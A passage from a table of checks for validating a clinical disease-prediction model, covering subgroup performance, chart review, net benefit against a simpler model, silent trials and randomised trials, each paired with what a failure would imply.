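| 8 | It works for each age group, sex and ethnic group | Doctors should not use it for the groups where it fails, or where too few data exist to tell |
| 9 | Chart review confirms that the predicted diseases are real and new | It predicts coding, or detects existing disease, instead of forecasting |
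| 10 | Its net benefit is higher than that of a simpler model | The simpler model is the better choice |
| 11 | It performs as well in a silent trial as it did on past records | Live data differ from the test data, or an earlier test missed some leakage |
| 12 | Patients do better in a randomised trial | The predictions may be accurate, but using them in this way has not been shown to help |
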